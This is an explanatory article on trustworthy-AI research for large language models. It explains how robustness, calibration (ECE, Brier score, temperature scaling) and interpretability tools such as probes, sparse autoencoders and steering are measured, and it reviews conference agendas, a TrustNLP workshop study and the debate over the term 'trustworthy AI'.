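# Trustworthy AI as a research agenda: how interpretability, robustness and calibration relate in large language models

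## The three properties and how each is measured

Trustworthy AI research studies the properties, beyond average accuracy, that researchers think an AI system needs to deserve trust. These include robustness, calibration and interpretability. Robustness is how well a system's performance holds when its inputs change. Calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a system arrives at its outputs. In much recent work on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, researchers claim that these properties support one another, e.g. that a model is easier to make robust when people understand how it works. Evaluating such claims requires knowing what researchers measure when they report each property, since they often use the same word for different measurements.

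### Robustness and reliability

Imagine a bank that tests a model on 1,000 questions from its own customers. The model answers 900 correctly, so its accuracy on these clean inputs is 0.90. The bank then opens in another country, where customers ask about different products and phrase their questions differently, and accuracy falls to 0.80. Finally, the bank hires someone to reword the original questions, keeping their meaning, until the model errs, and accuracy falls to 0.35. The questions from abroad are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or tune a model and the data it receives in use. The reworded questions are adversarial examples, inputs that someone alters on purpose, often slightly, to make the model err.

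The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) puts both in symbols. With X for the input and Y for the correct answer, a shift means that P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), and an adversarial change takes (X, Y) to (X + δ, Y), so that the input moves by δ while the correct answer stays put. This notation suits images, where δ can be a faint change in pixel values. Text has no such continuum, and researchers have to state which edits they allow. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly builds the set of allowed attacks, 𝔄, into the definition:

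$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

Here f is the model and "sup" is the highest risk that any allowed attack achieves. If risk is the error rate, and three allowed attacks produce error rates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.65, robustness is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, and the two weaker attacks do not affect it. Testers who try only some of the allowed attacks can therefore overestimate robustness but never underestimate it. The same work distinguishes robustness from stability, which is how little a model's output distribution changes when the input changes slightly. The distinction matters because a model can be perfectly stable while giving the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

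Robustness to changes that nobody designed to cause harm is more often measured as an average than as a worst case. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as browsers and databases. They divided accuracy under changed conditions by baseline accuracy and capped the ratio at 1. For the bank's new customers, the ratio would be 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. A fall from 0.45 to 0.40 gives the same result, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline. Perhaps surprisingly, across 15 models, tool failures and reformatted data reduced most agents' accuracy only slightly, while rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced some agents' accuracy considerably. The study excluded adversarial attacks, so a high score is not evidence that an agent can resist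 them.

Reliability is a narrower property, meaning how consistently a system gives correct answers in the use its makers intend. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework now under revision, distinguishes it from robustness using definitions from an international standard. Reliability is the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". The bank's model may be reliable at home but not robust, because its accuracy drops abroad. A model that is right 55% of the time at home, abroad and under attack is robust, but few people would call it reliable.

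Usage varies, however. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency across repeated runs, predictability and safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides reliability into six parts, adding how well an agent recovers from errors and how well people can govern it. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 months of new models brought only small gains in reliability, which they measure as an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, not as correctness in ordinary use.

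### Calibration and discrimination

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the answers to which it assigns confidence p are correct. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, for example, we expect 80 to be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer, which is right or wrong, cannot show that a confidence of 0.8 was appropriate.

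Because a finite test never supplies enough answers at every exact value of p, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

M is the number of bins, n the number of answers and |B_m| the number in bin m. The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the confidence p_i of each answer and a label y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared difference:

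$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. For example, a model might give 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 42/60 = 0.7, which is 0.2 below the model's confidence. Accuracy in the second group is 24/40 = 0.6, which matches it. Weighting each gap by the group's share of answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while each right answer at 0.6 adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 0.42 + 14.58 + 3.84 + 5.76 = 24.6, and dividing by 100 answers gives 0.246.

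Now suppose the model reported a confidence of 0.66 for every answer. Its ECE would be 0, since 66 of the 100 answers are right, but the scores would not help a user decide which answers to double-check. They would lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table compares the original confidences with the constant 0.66 and with a repaired version in which 0.7 replaces every 0.9.

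| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |

The constant also beats the original on the Brier score, which penalizes miscalibration and rewards discrimination in a single number. In this example, the overconfident group adds 0.024 to the score (0.6 × 0.2²), whereas the weak separation between the groups subtracts only about 0.002. Once the overconfidence is corrected, the version that still separates the groups scores slightly better than the constant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that predicting the overall accuracy every time can push ECE towards zero, while the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. It adds that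 ECE depends on the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify. Wide bins can hide errors because an overconfident group and an underconfident one cancel if they land in the same bin.

In real systems, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than those of early 2024. Discrimination had generally improved on a benchmark of simulated customer service, but not on one of general assistant tasks, where it had worsened in some of the newest models. A claim that a method makes a model "know when it is wrong" therefore needs measurements of both properties. Developers sometimes report neither. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6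 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although they offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides a model's logits by a single number, T. Logits are the raw scores that the network computes for each option before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. In a two-way choice, the probabilities depend only on the gap g between the two logits, and the favoured option gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A gap of ln 9 (about 2.2) therefore gives a confidence of 0.9. With T = 2, the gap halves to ln 3 and confidence falls to 0.75. The same option is still favoured, so accuracy does not change.

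Researchers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on labelled examples the model did not see in training. This changes nothing inside the network. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective for image classifiers of the time. It cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on a set of images in 100 classes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applied the same step to later classifiers to reveal differences in calibration between models that general over- or underconfidence can mask.

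Temperature scaling adjusts every answer with the same parameter, so it can improve calibration for some answers while worsening it for others. If the 100 questions above were two-way choices, T = 2 would lower 0.9 to 0.75, close to the group's accuracy of 0.7, but it would also lower the well-calibrated 0.6 to 0.55. ECE would fall from 0.12 to about 0.05. AUROC would remain at 0.55, because in a two-way choice scaling preserves the order of the answers. (With more than two options, it preserves the order of the options within each question, but answers to different questions can change places.) Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only method in its linear family that leaves all of a model's choices unchanged, which partly explains its popularity. Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to fit T and the examples met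 later come from the same distribution. When they don't, the chosen T has no guarantee.

Chatbot users may know "temperature" as a setting that makes text more or less varied. The arithmetic is the same, but a person chooses the value by taste instead of fitting it to labelled data.

### Whose confidence: token probabilities and stated confidence

An LLM's confidence can be measured in several ways, whereas an image classifier has one obvious confidence score. An LLM generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers would score low merely for being long, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is called token confidence. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities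 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "80%". Researchers can also sample several answers to the same question and use the share that agree.

These scores can differ for the same answer, and how a score is computed matters as much as which score is used. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran five open models on four question-answering datasets, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token probabilities. The token score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked the model for an answer and a probability. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. Stated confidence therefore discriminated better than the token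 score computed after the bare question, but worse than the one computed after the full prompt. The change in preceding text also reversed which score had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

The two also overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes a token score from the model's confidence statement. When the model is about to write the first decimal of its confidence, the method averages the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, counting each digit as the midpoint of its range. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92, although the written answer would begin with 0.9.

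Most people see a model's text but not its probabilities, so stated confidence is the only kind available to them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models tend to put nearly all their stated confidences near the top of the range, however well they perform. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask that any report of calibration name the signal it tested, which seems like a minimum requirement.

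### Looking inside: explanations, probes, autoencoders and steering

Interpretability once referred mostly to models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. No one can read an LLM that way. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability work on LLMs into explaining single outputs and studying the models' internal workings.

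A post-hoc explanation accounts for one prediction after the fact, usually by scoring the parts of the input. LIME, a widely used method, makes many variants of an input, e.g. by deleting words, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the large one near that input. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. They might show, for example, that "refund" pushed the prediction one way and "yesterday" hardly mattered. An LLM can also write an explanation of its own answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that the model generates such text separately, to be plausible, and that the text is not a record of its internal computation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed.

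Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to find the computations that cause its behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, the natural place to look is the residual stream. This is a running vector, often thousands of numbers long, that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits for the next token. A layer can pass information to later layers at the same position only through this vector, which researchers can record or alter at any point.

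A linear probe tests whether one layer of a model contains information about a label, such as whether the model's answer was correct. The researcher collects the layer's activation vectors for many inputs with known labels and fits a weighted sum of each vector's entries to predict the label. If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer contains information about the label in a form that is easy to extract. This finding is correlational, so the model may never use that information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the label, such as the difficulty of the topic.

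A probe finds only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, set out the basic version. An activation x with N entries goes in. An encoder turns it into a code z with D entries, where D is larger than N, and sets negative values to zero:

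$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i\, d_i$$

The reconstruction x′ adds up the dictionary directions d_i in the amounts that z prescribes. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total size of the code, with λ setting the balance. A small case shows what the penalty does. Let x = (2, 2), and let the dictionary contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Two units each of the first pair rebuild x at a cost of 4λ. About 2.83 units of the diagonal alone rebuild it equally well at a cost of 2.83λ, and so training favours the single direction. The dictionary has to be larger than the layer because networks appear to store more features than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

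The output is a list of active features for each input. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is active and names it, e.g. "legal language". The evidence at this stage is again correlational, because the name is based on the texts that activate the feature.

Steering is an intervention in which the researcher adds a multiple of a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, then compares the resulting text with what the model writes without the addition. The vector may be an SAE direction, the weights of a probe, or the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. Because the researcher changes only the activations, any difference in output is an effect of that change. Atakishiyev and colleagues review a 2024 experiment on GPT2-medium and Llama-2-7B in which subtracting particular vectors from the residual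 stream could eliminate toxic outputs. Bereska and colleagues cite similar evidence for SAE features, where steering produced predictable changes in behaviour. A steering experiment can establish that pushing the model along v alters what it writes, but not whether the undisturbed model relies on v to produce the same behaviour.

Researchers can compute robustness and calibration from a model's outputs and an answer key, without examining its internals, and two laboratories that agree on the test can compare their numbers. Interpretability has no agreed single score. Probe accuracy, SAE reconstruction error and the size of a steering vector's effect describe the tool or its effect on one model, and checking whether an interpretation is correct takes separate tests. It is therefore more accurate to treat interpretability as a means of inquiry. Read literally, the claim that interpretability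 improves calibration must mean that someone learned something from a model's internals, acted on it, and then measured a lower ECE or Brier score than they could have obtained without examining those internals.

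## What conferences and benchmarks count as trustworthy AI

Computer scientists took the first properties used to define trustworthy AI from research on secure software, and policymakers, survey writers and conference organizers have since added some and dropped others. No one derived the list of properties from a theory of trust. Most versions include robustness and interpretability, but very few include calibration, even though it has a clearer mathematical definition than many of the properties they do include.

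### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, traces the idea to work on computers and networks. In 1999 the US National Academies published *Trust in Cyberspace*, which laid the foundations of "trustworthy computing", and from 2001 the National Science Foundation ran a series of research programs on the subject. Bill Gates used the phrase in a January 2002 memo to Microsoft's staff, citing a company white paper that listed security, privacy, reliability and business integrity as the pillars of trustworthy computing. Wing writes that two decades later, a trustworthy computing system meant one with six overlapping properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI systems she adds an open-ended list that includes accuracy on new data, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical use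 of data.

Wing wanted AI researchers to borrow a method as well as a name. In formal verification, an engineer proves mathematically that a program M has a property P for every possible input, for example that its parallel processes never get stuck waiting for one another. Computer scientists write this as M ⊨ P. Developers intend a machine-learned model to work only on certain kinds of data, so Wing adds a term D for the assumptions about the data:

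$$D, M \models P$$

Here P might be robustness, and D might be every image that someone could produce by slightly rotating or darkening a test image. Fairness and privacy can take the same form. The approach covers only properties with a mathematical definition, and Wing accepts that transparency and ethics may not have one. Calibration is on neither of her lists, but it would fit easily because it is already defined in terms of probabilities over a collection of answers.

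By the time Wing wrote, European policymakers had made the phrase popular. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, could not find its origin but associates its spread with a draft that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in December 2018. The group received more than 500 comments and presented its final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both a system's technical performance and its social environment. This is much broader than the robustness researchers measure by rewording questions. The group also set seven requirements, which Altiorem's library entry, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, lists in full. They include human oversight and societal wellbeing, and testing a model's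 outputs could not establish either by itself.

*Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) turned the European guidelines into an agenda for computer scientists. The survey starts from the guidelines' four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and reviews technical work on six dimensions. Liu and colleagues consider human agency and oversight, one of the seven European requirements, just as important as these six, but postpone it because few computational methods for it existed. Their list therefore reflects which problems had a technical literature in 2021 as well as which ones matter for trust.

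Benchmarks for large language models narrowed the list further, to properties that a test can score. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe two benchmarks that they regard as established. DecodingTrust (2023) tests GPT models for properties including toxicity, bias, privacy and two kinds of robustness. TrustLLM (2024) sets out eight principles but tests only six, leaving out transparency and one other. Neither benchmark measures explainability, so interpretability was missing from these tests even though it was well established in statements of principle.

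### Where calibration belongs

The table shows each list's headings and which one, if any, mentions calibration. A long document can discuss calibration without giving it a heading. The last row is the scheme of Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests of agents appeared in the previous section. They set out to measure reliability, not trustworthiness as a whole.

| List | Headings | Heading that mentions calibration |
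|---|---|---|
| Wing, for computing | reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability, usability | none |
| Wing, additions for AI | accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability/explainability, ethics | none |
| EU expert group | accountability, transparency, human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and data governance, societal and environmental wellbeing | none |
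| Liu and colleagues | safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, environmental wellbeing | none |
| DecodingTrust | toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, privacy, machine ethics, fairness | none |
| TrustLLM | truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency, accountability | none |
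| Gupta and colleagues | fairness and bias, robustness and adversarial attacks, privacy, machine ethics and safety, truthfulness, explainability | truthfulness |
| Rabanser and colleagues | consistency, robustness, predictability, safety | predictability |

Gupta and colleagues define truthfulness to include factual accuracy, hallucination (a model's presentation of false statements as fact), calibration and uncertainty estimation. This is convenient for sorting papers, but a well-calibrated model can still often be wrong. A model that is right 55% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, yet almost half of its answers are false. A truthfulness score that averaged accuracy with calibration would not show which of the two had changed. Placing calibration under reliability, as Rabanser and colleagues do, has a similar drawback if readers see only the combined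 score.

### Calls for papers in machine learning and data mining

The 2026 call for papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists "trustworthy machine learning" as one of ten topics and gives reliability, causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy, robustness and safety as examples. Calibration is not among these examples, but researchers could plausibly submit papers on it under that topic, under "probabilistic methods" or under "evaluation".

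In the neighbouring field of data mining, which extracts patterns and knowledge from large collections of data, the 2026 call for the *Research Track* at KDD, the field's conference on knowledge discovery and data mining, has a heading called "Trustworthy and Responsible Data Science". Its examples include adversarial robustness, interpretability and fairness, but the list begins with data security, data privacy, data transparency and accountability, and also includes ethical data processing and algorithmic auditing. The pairing of "trustworthy" with "responsible" may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues observe that discussions of responsible AI include principles for the people who use and govern a system, whereas trustworthy AI concentrates on the technology. Auditing and accountability are largely about those people. The year before, KDD's organizers held a day of talks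 on responsible AI in Toronto. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Responsible AI Special Day at KDD2025* (2025), one of the aims was to help build "trustworthy AI systems", so the two labels are hardly distinct in practice.

The *Call for Research Track Papers* for the 2026 IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM) has no heading for trustworthy AI. It groups security and privacy with the efficiency of data-mining systems, and separately encourages work on ethical data analytics and interpretable modeling. Workshops partly fill the gap, such as one in ICDM's 2025 program on "adaptable, reliable, and responsible learning".

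Two workshops devoted to trustworthiness show the contrast between the fields more clearly. The *Workshop on Trustworthy Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (TrustKDD) took place in November 2025 at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* took place in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. The table compares the topics listed in the five calls, but for ICML and KDD it covers only the topics under the trustworthiness heading.

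| Topic | ICML | KDD | ICDM | TrustKDD | ICLR workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability or explainability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robustness | yes | adversarial only | changing environments | yes | yes |
| Privacy | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fairness | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Safety | yes | no | no | harmful outputs | yes |
| Confidence or uncertainty | no | no | no | no | yes |
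| Accountability or auditing | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Quality or ethical handling of data | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Energy use | no | no | no | yes | no |

Unlike the machine-learning organizers, the data-mining organizers stress how data is handled before a model produces an answer. TrustKDD invited papers on cleaning, combining, labeling and valuing data, partly to limit the harm from low-quality or AI-generated material. Its organizers reason that noise and bias in data lower the quality of the knowledge people extract from it, which leads to worse decisions. In the earlier example of a bank's question-answering model, a machine-learning researcher would probably reword the questions or look inside the model, while a data-mining researcher might first ask who decided which answers were correct and whether the question set exposed customers' personal details. TrustKDD also asked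 for work on energy-efficient training and on uses such as recommendation systems, education and healthcare.

Of the five workshops, only the ICLR one named mechanistic interpretability, and only it listed confidence estimation and uncertainty quantification. Its call did not mention fairness or privacy, but the organizers accepted some papers on both. Two of the 20 papers chosen for talks have "fairness" in their titles. Among these 20 and the 124 posters, five titles contain "calibration" or "calibrated". Calls for papers are thus only a rough guide to what a field produces, and all five invite submissions on topics they don't list.

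The label also continues to spread. ACM's *Call for Papers* announces TRUST 2027, a conference on "trustworthy and responsible AI and computing systems", which brings the AI agenda back together with the computing agenda that Wing says it grew from. ACM plans six symposia and thirty further tracks, a scope so broad that it can exclude very little.

### Six years of papers at one workshop

To see what researchers publish under the label, Gupta and colleagues classified all 144 papers published from 2021 to 2026 at TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text). The workshop grew from 8 papers in 2021 to 41 in 2026.

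One member of the team read each title and abstract and marked which of the team's six dimensions were a primary focus, sometimes more than one. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon Nova Lite 2.0, independently labeled the papers using the same instructions. All three gave identical labels to 87 papers. The team member then reviewed the other 57 alongside the models' labels and decided the final ones.

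Before that review, each model matched the human on more than 90% of individual decisions. That figure overstates how well they agreed, since most papers plainly do not belong to most dimensions. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each annotator assigns 10 of 100 papers to a dimension, and 5 of those papers are the same. They agree on 90 papers, but they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of them by chance, so κ = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In the study, κ ranged from 0.51 for machine ethics and safety to 0.89 for fairness and bias. For truthfulness it was 0.65 with one model and 0.67 with the other. We should therefore put more weight on the yearly counts for fairness than on those for safety.

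| Year | Fairness and bias | Robustness and adversarial attacks | Privacy | Machine ethics and safety | Truthfulness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | 9 | 20 | 38 | 29 |

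Truthfulness grew fastest, from no papers in the first two years to 37% of papers in the last two. Some of these were calibration papers. For example, the annotators filed under truthfulness a 2023 study that estimates a model's confidence from its agreement across prompts and a 2024 study of stated confidence. Because the scheme has no category for calibration, the counts cannot show how much of the growth came from it.

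Explainability was a focus of 9 of the workshop's first 16 papers, in 2021 and 2022 (56%). It was a focus of 2 of 28 papers in 2023 (7%), two papers in 2025 and 13 of 41 in 2026 (32%). The 2026 count is higher than that of the first two years combined, but explainability's share of the program is smaller because the workshop has grown.

The methods had changed too. Many of the early papers gave post-hoc explanations of individual decisions. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rebound in 2026 to mechanistic interpretability, particularly linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. One team used sparse autoencoders to choose the layer at which to steer a model in several languages, and another used probes to track the concepts a model represents while it runs. At this workshop, at least, mechanistic interpretability became part of trustworthy AI by reviving an existing category.

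Gupta and colleagues think that the workshop's topics follow events elsewhere in AI. After companies released the first widely used chat models in late 2022, robustness, truthfulness and privacy each went from no papers to six. With so few papers, such jumps could happen by chance, but this is unlikely for robustness. If 6 in 28 papers had always been about robustness, the chance of finding none among the first 16 would have been about 2%. For privacy, which had one paper among the first 16, the figure is about 11%, and the topic nearly disappeared again after 2023. Even if the topics really changed, the chat models may not have been the cause, since the workshop more than tripled in size that year and presumably drew different authors.

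Gupta and colleagues also suggest why interest moved from explanations to calibration and later back again. People who have a model's weights can calculate which parts of an input influenced an answer, but people who use the model through a company's interface see only what it returns, so they look to factuality scores and calibration. When agents carry out long tasks, users need evidence about whole sequences of actions. Interest in explanations returned once researchers had new tools for studying a model's internals. This account is plausible, but Gupta and colleagues constructed it after the fact from four events and say they cannot tell whether the pattern will continue.

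To check whether TrustNLP is typical, the researchers collected papers from the main programs of four larger language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP). They kept the 2,169 papers whose titles contained at least one of 30 keywords and had Claude Sonnet 5 sort them into the same dimensions. TrustNLP's mix of topics was close to the average of the four. The evidence that TrustNLP is typical is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because the choice of keywords partly determines the mix and no human checked the labels. Calibration is not among the 14 keywords given as examples. The comparison also pools all the years, so it does not show whether explainability fell and recovered at the larger conferences too.

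They also caution that they covered only archival papers, mostly on English, from one workshop, and that the results may not hold for general machine-learning conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS. They do not discuss data mining. Several of them edited the workshop's proceedings, so they had helped select the work they were describing.

### A list without a theory

After reading 144 papers, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the field has no theory connecting fairness, robustness, factuality, privacy and calibration. They argue that DecodingTrust and TrustLLM list dimensions of trustworthiness without formalizing how one affects another. They want a framework that states the trade-offs, explains how requirements change with the way people use a model, and combines evidence from outputs with evidence from inside the model. Without one, they expect each new capability to start another separate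 line of research.

Earlier descriptions of the field leave the same gap. Liu and colleagues write that the properties of trustworthy AI "complement and reinforce each other", but they also report conflicts. For example, some defenses against adversarial examples make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Wing expects developers to give up some accuracy for fairness and notes that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Her formula expresses one property at a time, so a proof that a model is robust on the data D does not establish that it is calibrated on D.

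A list of desirable properties can be useful without a theory of how they relate. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system wants it to be robust, private and fair whether or not these properties are connected. The lack of a theory matters when someone treats progress on one property as evidence of progress on another. Interpretability and calibration both count as trustworthy AI, but that is no reason to expect work on one to improve the other.

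### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers object to the word "trustworthy". Freiman explains that many of them distinguish trust from reliance. A shelf that collapses disappoints the person who relied on it but does not betray them, as a trusted friend could. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this contrast in 1986, and Karen Jones concluded in 1996 that people cannot trust machinery. According to this argument, trusting someone means expecting them to act out of goodwill, because they have made a commitment, or because they know that someone is counting on them. Because an AI system has no goodwill and makes no commitments, the argument goes, people can rely on it but cannot trust it, so it cannot be trustworthy.

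Mark Ryan, in a 2020 paper that Freiman reviews, considers accounts that define trust as a calculation of how likely the other party is to perform as expected. People can make that calculation about a machine, but Ryan argues that it is only reliance, and he proposes that the field speak of "reliable AI" instead. Joanna Bryson adds that trust holds between peers, and that humans and AI systems are not peers. In her view, complexity does not excuse losing track of who is responsible, because car makers already answer for complex products. According to Freiman, these critics worry about the word "trust" because people who come to think a system can deserve it may blame the system when it causes harm, and those who built or deployed it may avoid responsibility.

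Defenders of the label "trustworthy AI" question the definition of trust. Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021), also in Freiman's review, point out that people speak of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution, none of which is a person. The institution is the weakest example, because a generous version of the traditional view already allows trust in groups of people, and a critic could say that a guide dog has something like goodwill. The prosthesis is the clearest case because it has no motives, so the critics are right about AI only if its wearer relies on it without trusting it. Ordinary usage favors the defenders, but people also say that they trust a ladder, which the critics would call loose talk. Weydner-Volkmann and Feiten (2021) defend the label on more practical grounds, arguing that talking about trust in technology draws attention to laypeople whom attacks or misuse leave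 vulnerable.

Another option is to keep the word and apply it to people. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Rieder, Simon and Wong, again in Freiman's account, treat an AI system as including the humans around it and set four conditions for trusting the whole. It must be reliable enough to meet people's expectations, its limitations must be monitored and communicated to those who trust it, it must take account of their interests, and they must have information about its inner workings and its goals, including financial ones. Better calibration could help communicate the system's limitations and better interpretability could help disclose how it works, but neither would make a company attend to the interests of vulnerable users.

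The dispute over the term "trustworthy AI" has little effect on the field's experiments. Accuracy under rewording and expected calibration error both measure how far people can rely on a model, and neither measure would change if the field used another name. Ryan's replacement, "reliability", would also cause some confusion because it already refers to one of the seven properties on ICML's list. Freiman sympathizes with the critics but expects "trustworthy AI" to remain in use.

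### The charge of marketing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the expert group's 52 members, attacked the label "trustworthy AI" the same week the group presented its guidelines. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called it "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy, and described the surrounding ethics debate as decoration for an investment strategy. Freiman quotes him calling it "a marketing narrative invented by industry". Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his broader accusation that technology firms fund academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation.

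Metzinger was less dismissive of the guidelines than of the label. In the same piece he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject, and AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* quotes him praising them in similar terms. Freiman recommends separating the complaint about how the group worked from the complaint about the concept, since industry could have had too much influence over a good idea. He also reports that the EU, the United States and China later built on the concept in legislation and other initiatives, which suggests that it did more than postpone regulation. The resulting laws may still have been weaker than they would otherwise have been.

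Companies help define the research field. Of the 13 people who wrote the TrustNLP study, 11 work for companies, mostly Amazon or Meta. Their conclusions do little to promote their employers, however. They write that the field has no unifying theory and that documenting failures is not the same as preventing them.

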